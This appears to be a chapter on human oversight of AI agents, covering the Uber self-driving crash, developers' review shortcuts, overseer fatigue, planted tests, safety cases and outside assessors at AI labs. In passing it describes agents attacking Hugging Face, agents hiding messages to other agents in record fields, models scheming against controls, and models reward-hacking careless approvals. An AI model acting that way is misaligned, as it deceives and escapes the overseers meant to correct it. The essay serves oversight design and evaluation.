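Uber had designed the one-second delay to avoid hard braking for false alarms and to let the operator take control. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to respond.

The operator had completed this route 73 times in self-driving mode, and Uber had rewarded her for her performance a few months earlier. Her phone streamed a television programme throughout the trip, and she spent nearly a third of it looking down. On an earlier pass along the same stretch of road, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break.

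Uber had a camera pointed at the operator, but supervisors told the NTSB that they rarely reviewed the videos. About five months before the crash, Uber had stopped putting a second operator in each car. It had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking during self-driving because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

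The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. In the commentary *Death By Uber 4*, Marc Green objects that a loss of vigilance was inevitable after so many routine trips, so the blame should not fall mainly on the operator. That does not fully explain why a show was already playing when the trip began. However, the NTSB itself writes that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, and Uber relied on one person as its main protection against a known weakness in the software.

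When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two operators in each car and installed a camera system that raises an alert if the driver looks away for several seconds. It also kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on. The braking is probably the most dependable of these safeguards, because it works even if both operators are distracted.

### How developers supervise coding agents

Developers who supervise coding agents usually have more time than a driver, but much more to check. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Twelve of the developers used agents daily, and 13 had at least seven years of programming experience. The researchers asked what they did before, during and after an agent's work, and sorted the answers into four forms of oversight:

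- *A priori control* takes place before the task. Developers write standing instructions, set permissions and list things the agent must not delete.
- *Co-planning* means agreeing an approach with the agent and dividing the work into small pieces. Some developers write the most important lines of code themselves.
- *Real-time monitoring* means watching the agent work and stepping in. Developers rarely did this, and most never looked closely at the agent's reasoning.
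- *Post hoc review* means checking and correcting the result. Developers talked about this most.

The lack of monitoring may be due to the small size of the tasks, which the agent often finished quickly. Review was still not easy. One developer who wanted to change a font size spent quite a bit of time working out how the agent's code worked. Developers also felt they had to review everything again after each correction, because the agent might have changed other parts of the code.

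To save time, they used four shortcuts. The table adds an example of how each could fail.

| Shortcut | Why it is attractive | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the agent's plan as a record of what it did | A plan is much shorter than the code | The agent departs from the plan halfway through |
| Treat passing tests as proof that the code is correct | Test results take seconds to read | The tests omit the case that matters, perhaps because the agent wrote them |
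| Skim the code, the summary or a diagram | It reveals missing parts and obvious mistakes | The fault is in one line that looks ordinary |
| Trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects | The developer lacks the knowledge to check | The agent is wrong and nobody involved can tell |

One participant released a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit". He had the power to reject it but said he was not competent to judge it.

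Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, because nobody can examine everything an agent does. But one developer still approved every line of important code because colleagues relied on him to know exactly how it worked, while others let agents run freely on prototypes. Matching effort to the stakes is sensible, provided the prototype doesn't later become the product.

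The study describes what some experienced users do, but it cannot establish how common the shortcuts are or how many faults they let through. Twelve of the 17 participants worked for Microsoft, as did the researchers. The interviews predate the much more capable agents of late 2026, which take on longer tasks, so developers may now have more reason to monitor them and even less time to review the results.

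### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that using agents weakens the abilities people need to oversee them. An agent produces more plans, actions and explanations than its user can follow, so the user approves them quickly, does less of the underlying work and becomes less familiar with it. Over time, the user becomes less able to recognise mistakes, and beginners may never learn to.

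They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train models on people's ratings and judge agents partly by whether users approve of their actions. If tired users approve confident, easily skimmed summaries without checking them, training on those approvals may teach the model to write more such summaries, which would give the next user even less reason to look closely. This would be a form of reward hacking, because the model would score highly by getting careless approval.

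Experiments support the claim that attention declines within a session; Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as they saw more prompts. The evidence that using AI causes a lasting loss of skill is more preliminary. It includes users' own accounts and a study that found lower brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but neither measures how well people catch an agent's mistakes. The feedback loop is a hypothesis, which a developer could test by checking whether approved work still passes independent audits as training continues.

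Mitchell and colleagues argue against assuming that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns pages for people to assess, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan already under way. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents improve. People will probably learn which kinds of mistake a particular agent makes, but that knowledge may be out of date when a new model replaces the agent.

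### Remedies and their costs

Some remedies add deliberate friction. For example, a reviewer records their own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answers a question such as what evidence would change their mind. In a 2021 experiment, Buçinca and colleagues found that such measures can reduce overreliance on AI. They also take time, and Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users may dislike them. If a company lets users switch these measures off, people in a hurry, who need them most, will probably do so.

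Other remedies help overseers regain context. An interface can show what the agent is trying to do, what it has changed and what it will do next, and can group related changes. Even with a good display, catching up takes time. If an overseer needs ten minutes and the agent takes 160 actions an hour, the agent will take about 27 more actions in the meantime. Pausing the agent first is therefore safer, as long as it can stop in a safe state.

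Practising without the agent helps overseers keep their skills. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them a simulator if that was impractical. Half an hour in an eight-hour shift is about 6 per cent of working time. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody knows about, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. Her final irony was that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training.

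Rotation and breaks limit fatigue. If two people take half-hour turns and need five minutes for each handover, handovers use a sixth of their watching time. Longer turns would reduce that share but exceed the limit Bainbridge gives for watching a quiet display.

Psychologists have tested remedies for the rare-target effect more directly, and many failed. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) report in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that showing searchers which parts of a screen they had missed did not help, and that making them wait before answering did not remove the effect. Results for using two searchers were mixed.

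Making targets less rare worked better. Becker and colleagues asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls on 250 screens, a tenth of which had a T. The students found more of the Ts when the researchers added 50 extra screens, half or all of them with a T, and told the students afterwards whether there had been one. False alarms did not increase significantly. However, the students had a fifth more screens to search, and in a further experiment the benefit depended on how often the extra screens contained the same target. Planted fraudulent invoices might therefore do little to help a clerk notice an agent deleting records.

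*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that bursts of frequent targets also improved detection in earlier experiments but increased false alarms. Incentives are another option. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets better when rewards were unequal, though rarity still influenced them more than reward did. An employer could apply this by giving credit for mistakes caught instead of cases cleared.

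Companies can also measure the overseers, for example by checking whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is workplace surveillance, and that managers may use the data to judge staff. Reviewers who know the company times them can also delay clicking "approve" without reading any more than they did before.

### When required oversight makes things worse

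A rule that requires human oversight may do harm if people cannot do the checking it assigns them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) surveyed 40 such policies and argues that the evidence suggests people cannot provide the oversight they require. The requirement then gives a false sense of security and legitimises faulty or controversial algorithms. An agency can point to the official who has the final say, leave the algorithm's faults unfixed, and let that official take the blame when something goes wrong.

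The Tempe case is an example of this shift in responsibility. Uber's software could not anticipate pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and the company relied on the operator to compensate. The NTSB then named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, and Arizona prosecutors said Uber was not criminally liable, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019).

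Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm and to obtain democratic review and approval before adopting it. This suits governments better than private companies, which do not normally put their AI agents to a public vote. Walter proposes using human monitors only where there is proof that they prevent harm in the case at hand, a test that any organisation could apply.

Others think we should demand better oversight. Prospect's *Human oversight is crucial for automated decision making*, written in response to a British proposal to weaken data protection law, argues that the law should require genuine oversight and prohibit decisions that an official merely rubber-stamps. Enforcing this would be hard, because an official who agrees with nearly every recommendation may be careless or supervising a very good system. Gaube and colleagues accept that poorly designed oversight can create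 an illusion of control, and they propose layered oversight, judged by whether it reduces harm.

These replies rest on the hope that better-designed oversight will work better than the kind Green surveyed, and they do not refute his evidence. That hope is plausible for a few clear, slow decisions, but much less so for hundreds of prompts a day. In the meantime, an organisation can ask whether it would still use the system if the overseer missed as many errors as people miss in realistic tests. If not, appointing an overseer does not make the system acceptable.

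### AI help for overseers

AI can take over some of the checking that people do badly. Automated checks aren't affected by fatigue and can confirm facts that need no judgement, such as whether a payment matches an order. Models can also summarise long logs, draw diagrams of unfamiliar code or review another model's work. Mitchell and colleagues suggest "guardian agents" that monitor the interaction between a person and an agent and alert the person when oversight seems to be weakening.

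Help of this kind can also add work. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which computer assistance made performance worse, because operators still made the decisions and also had to check the computer. An assistant that comments on every action gives the overseer a second stream of text to read, so it is most useful if it replaces a check or draws attention to something specific.

A more serious risk is that the assistant and the agent make the same mistakes. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues gave two agents the same prompt and trusted the result more if they agreed. How much their agreement is worth depends on how often they are wrong together. Suppose each gives the wrong answer to 10 per cent of yes-or-no questions:

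| Overlap in their errors | Both right | Both wrong | Chance that an agreed answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 81% | 1% | 98.8% |
| Half of each agent's errors shared | 85% | 5% | 94.4% |
| All errors shared | 90% | 10% | 90% |

A second agent that makes all the same errors as the first will always agree with it, and so adds nothing. Models from different developers may share fewer errors, but they can still learn the same misconception from similar training data or accept the same forged document. An assistant that reads an agent's explanation may also adopt the agent's point of view, as METR found when it used a model to review transcripts of the Hugging Face attack.

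Overseers therefore need some information that does not pass through either model. Bainbridge mentions a similar precaution for industrial plants, where displays wired directly to the instruments would show the main information and software would supply the details. A clerk's approval prompts can show the bank's records, with the assistant's comments below. Letting the clerk decide some cases before seeing any comments would also help, because an overseer who always follows an assistant's advice gets no practice in judging the agent without it.

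## Checking that the oversight works

A company can have a named overseer, a stop button and a complete log of approvals and still prevent very little harm. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by the harm it prevents, which requires comparing the harm the system does under oversight with the harm it would have done without it.

Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding ways for human oversight to succeed. In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, the person finds bad outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, the person also leaves good outputs alone, well enough that person and system together do better than either would alone. The number of interventions doesn't show which of these has been achieved. For example, a clerk who blocks 80 payments in a year, 50 of which were correct, has stopped 30 mistakes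 but also delayed 50 correct payments.

Incident counts are not much better, because serious failures are rare. A company could go a quarter without one because its oversight is good, or because its agent happened to behave well under poor oversight.

### Planted tests

Airports have the same problem, since hardly any passenger carries a bomb. Many airports use threat image projection, in which software adds pre-recorded X-ray images of weapons to the images of some real bags. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that airports use it to improve detection and to identify screeners who miss too much, and that many countries require it.

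An organisation can test the overseers of an AI agent in a similar way. It might give a clerk an invoice with a fraudster's bank details, or give a code reviewer a change that would leak customer records. The software has to make sure that approval has no effect, as in Anthropic's experiment, where the dangerous commands never ran. Mylius includes such a test in the control structure for a research agent. A periodic evaluator uses synthetic attacks to check the human auditor as well as the automated monitors and input filters.

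To show with 95 per cent confidence that an overseer catches at least 90 per cent of planted cases, the organisation needs 29 catches in a row. The calculation is the same as for clean test runs, with 0.9<sup>28</sup> at 5.2 per cent, just above the 5 per cent limit, and 0.9<sup>29</sup> at 4.7 per cent. Showing a rate of at least 99 per cent takes 299 catches in a row.

Even an overseer who catches 95 per cent of cases has only a 23 per cent chance of catching 29 in a row and passing the test. If a manager responds by restarting the count after each miss, a mediocre overseer will eventually pass too, so it is better to fix the number of cases and the permitted misses beforehand. With one miss allowed, the overseer needs to catch 45 of 46.

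An overseer who refuses everything would pass any of these tests. *Detection measures for visual inspection* sorts screeners' decisions into four outcomes, by whether the bag holds a threat and whether the screener reports one.

 That paper's scheme suits an agent's overseer equally well, so the organisation should also record how often the overseer refuses harmless actions.

Even a well-scored test can overstate how well the overseer performs. Riz à Porta and colleagues note that some projected images look unrealistic, which could make the method less effective, and an unconvincing fake invoice has the same weakness. Planting cases also makes bad cases more common, which by itself helps people notice them. A catch rate measured while one case in 20 is planted may therefore fall once the planting stops.

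Overseers also need to act on what they notice. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's staff correctly traced a real alert to the company's agents but let the test continue. A planted case should therefore run until somebody stops the simulated agent, and some cases should arrive at night or on a Sunday.

### Behaviour that nobody thought to plant

Planted cases can only test for behaviour that someone has already imagined. If a clerk catches 29 planted false bank details in a row, that doesn't show whether they would notice the agent leaving messages for other agents in the notes field of a supplier's record. Planting false details in another 270 invoices would measure the clerk's catch rate for that error more precisely, but it still wouldn't test whether they would notice the messages.

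Bringing in people who did not design the safeguards widens the range of cases tested. A member of METR's staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. An organisation can also brief its overseers on some kinds of failure and test them on others. This measures how well they cope with failures that are new to them, although the tester already knows about those failures.

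Past surprises are also useful evidence if the organisation records who noticed each one. In the UK AI Security Institute's incident, general security monitoring raised the alarm after three days, and an outside software maintainer had already refused the malicious code. If an organisation learns of most surprises from outsiders or by luck, its overseers are probably weaker than their test scores suggest.

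### Measures worth tracking

Carlucci and colleagues propose that auditors look at regular operating figures, because a written description of safeguards cannot show whether they still work after six months of heavier use. The table lists the main figures, with examples of how each can mislead.

| Measure | A bad trend | How the figure can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time from alert to intervention | It grows, especially for the slowest cases | A ten-minute median hides an alert that waited nine hours overnight |
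| Share of agent activity monitored | It falls as use grows or as teams add new tools | A share of 98 per cent may leave out the most dangerous work |
| Reviews per reviewer | It rises while the time per review shrinks | It falls because the agent has stopped referring cases |
| Number and age of permission exceptions | Exceptions accumulate, and temporary ones never end | One broad exception replaces ten narrow ones |

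The share of sessions that are monitored matters more than the total number. Suppose a company's agents go from 10,000 sessions a month to 25,000, and monitored sessions go from 9,500 to 18,000. Coverage has dropped from 95 to 72 per cent, and unmonitored sessions have grown from 500 to 7,000, even though the monitoring team can truthfully report that it covers nearly twice as many sessions as before.

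A company should report monitoring coverage separately for its riskiest activities, because overall coverage doesn't show which activities go unmonitored. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI monitored most use of its internal coding agents, but not the hacking tests from which agents attacked Hugging Face.

None of these figures measures the quality of a review. Carlucci and colleagues suggest measuring it by sampling, for example by having a second person repeat a random selection of reviews without seeing the first verdict. If reviews per reviewer rise by half and the sampled quality holds, the reviewers had time to spare, but if it falls, the company has found the workload at which its oversight starts to fail.

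### The safety case

Test results and operating figures need an argument to connect them to a decision. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. It states a claim, gives reasons for believing it and cites evidence for each reason. A good one also lists its defeaters, which are facts that would break the argument if true.

Suppose a company wants a coding agent to work on its billing software for three months. The company's main claim is that the agent will not destroy any customer records that staff cannot restore within a day. The hazard analysis supplies the supporting claims.

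| Supporting claim | Why it matters | Evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot delete the backups | Staff can restore records whatever else it does | Staff tried with every credential the agent can reach | They overlooked a credential that works |
| Reviewers catch at least 90 per cent of changes that corrupt records | Few such changes reach the live system | 29 planted flaws caught in a row | Real flaws look different from planted ones |
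| Staff stop the agent within 15 minutes of an alert | The damage stays small enough to repair in a day | Unannounced drills, including weekends | Damage spreads faster, or no alert comes |
| The analysis covers every important way to lose records | The other evidence concerns only known routes | Hazard analysis, open-ended tests and past incidents | Records disappear by a route missing from the diagram |

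The last row covers unforeseen behaviour. The evidence for it is mostly that no surprises have appeared so far, and planting more flaws cannot fill that gap. Some of the other rows depend on it more than others. Reviewers may fail to recognise a new kind of corruption, but a backup the agent cannot reach protects the records whatever the agent does to the originals. The company should therefore base as much of its case as possible on limits like the backup.

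Mylius argues that nobody can be highly confident in a safety case without a systematic search for hazards. Even a systematic search may not be enough for the most capable models. Mylius cites Greenblatt's view that AI companies are unlikely to produce high-assurance cases, because it is hard to secure their systems and to deal with models that scheme against them.

Even a weaker case lets critics see which step to dispute. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A warning that should have prompted more caution may therefore have come too late. METR (2026) had earlier reviewed Anthropic's February report and expected the company to revise the public version.

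### Outside assessors inside the companies

A company that writes its own safety case has an interest in finding it convincing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that most AI developers had no mechanism for independent oversight of their safety decisions, so outsiders had little basis for judging those decisions. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to let outside assessors work inside their companies.

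*An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) describes the terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

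Three weeks later, METR published a detailed study of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, a much broader scope than the categories in the October announcement. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with four companies, reported no important redactions beyond those it noted in the text.

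A British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic about the missing evidence. In a letter on 4 December, White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, declined to provide it, saying it could help other developers move faster. White acknowledged that withholding the evidence makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

OpenAI's arrangement is more limited. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on 16 November: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Two of them have described their terms in public:

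- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They are investigating whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them, during training, testing and internal use. They may publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work.
- Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that its staff can read models' raw reasoning, but OpenAI decides on any request for more access. OpenAI can ask for redactions of non-public information, and Transluce will report which requests for access it refused.

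Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This restriction is serious because most of the agents in the Hugging Face incident ran on such a model. However, the full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody outside the company's management will see them.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but less sense for a finding that customers need to decide whether to keep using a model.

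Safety researchers told NPR that the programme falls far short of what OpenAI promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that their access does not match the employee-level access that chief executive Sam Altman pledged in September (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

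Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The point about authority is hard to answer, since a bank cannot dismiss its regulator. But METR publicly questioned Anthropic's judgement about the early-warning threshold, so the arrangement allows at least some unwelcome findings to become public.

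### Public totals and private data

Carlucci and colleagues propose that companies publish aggregate or redacted operating figures in their safety reports and give the complete data, in confidence, to a designated auditor. The auditor could be a national AI safety institute or a firm under contract. Publishing everything could help an attacker, because a list of permission exceptions shows where the defences are weak.

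For example, the public might learn that a company's median time from alert to intervention was 12 minutes. The auditor would see every alert, including those staff closed without acting, and could check whether the company had changed its definition of "intervention" since the last report. Current AI rules do not generally require companies to disclose such figures.

The dispute over METR's assessment shows where this could go wrong. Readers who cannot see the evidence have to trust the auditor, so the auditor needs the right to state publicly that a figure is misleading, even without revealing why. A company would also find it harder to dismiss a government institute than a contractor it pays.

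### Changing autonomy in response to the evidence

Without evidence, an agent's autonomy tends to grow as its users become more confident in it. Test results and operating figures give an organisation reason to restrict an agent as well as to trust it further, and they are a firmer basis for graduated autonomy than the agent's own record.

The main argument against using this evidence to justify relaxing limits is that it comes only from the current arrangement. New permissions allow behaviour that no planted case has covered, and reviewers who see fewer referrals may become less attentive.

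Tightening oversight can also make it worse. If a company responds to one missed case by doubling the number of cases it refers to a reviewer, the reviewer will have less time for each and will probably miss more. One miss is also weak evidence of poor oversight, since a reviewer who catches 95 per cent of cases has a 77 per cent chance of missing at least one in 29. Removing a permission or slowing the agent down is usually a better response than adding approvals.

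Restricting an agent should take less evidence than trusting it further, because misplaced trust may not show up until something irreversible has happened. For the same reason, more people should be able to stop a run than to restart it.

Sometimes the evidence supports neither change, and the right conclusion is that people cannot oversee the system well enough to deploy it. Suppose an agent takes 2,000 actions on each of 250 working days a year, and one action in 10,000 would cause a loss the organisation could not survive. The agent would attempt 500 such actions in ten years. To let through no more than one on average, its overseers would have to catch 99.8 per cent of them. Showing that they can would take about 1,500 planted test cases without a miss, or six years of testing at one case per working day. The result would cover only the kinds of action that somebody had thought to plant.

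The same finding is right when nobody can judge the agent's work in the time available, or when severe harm would arrive before anyone could respond and no delay or outside limit can prevent it. The finding applies to the proposed use and doesn't necessarily rule out others. The same agent might be acceptable if it worked in a closed test copy of the system and could only suggest changes, because a bad suggestion there does no damage until somebody adopts it.
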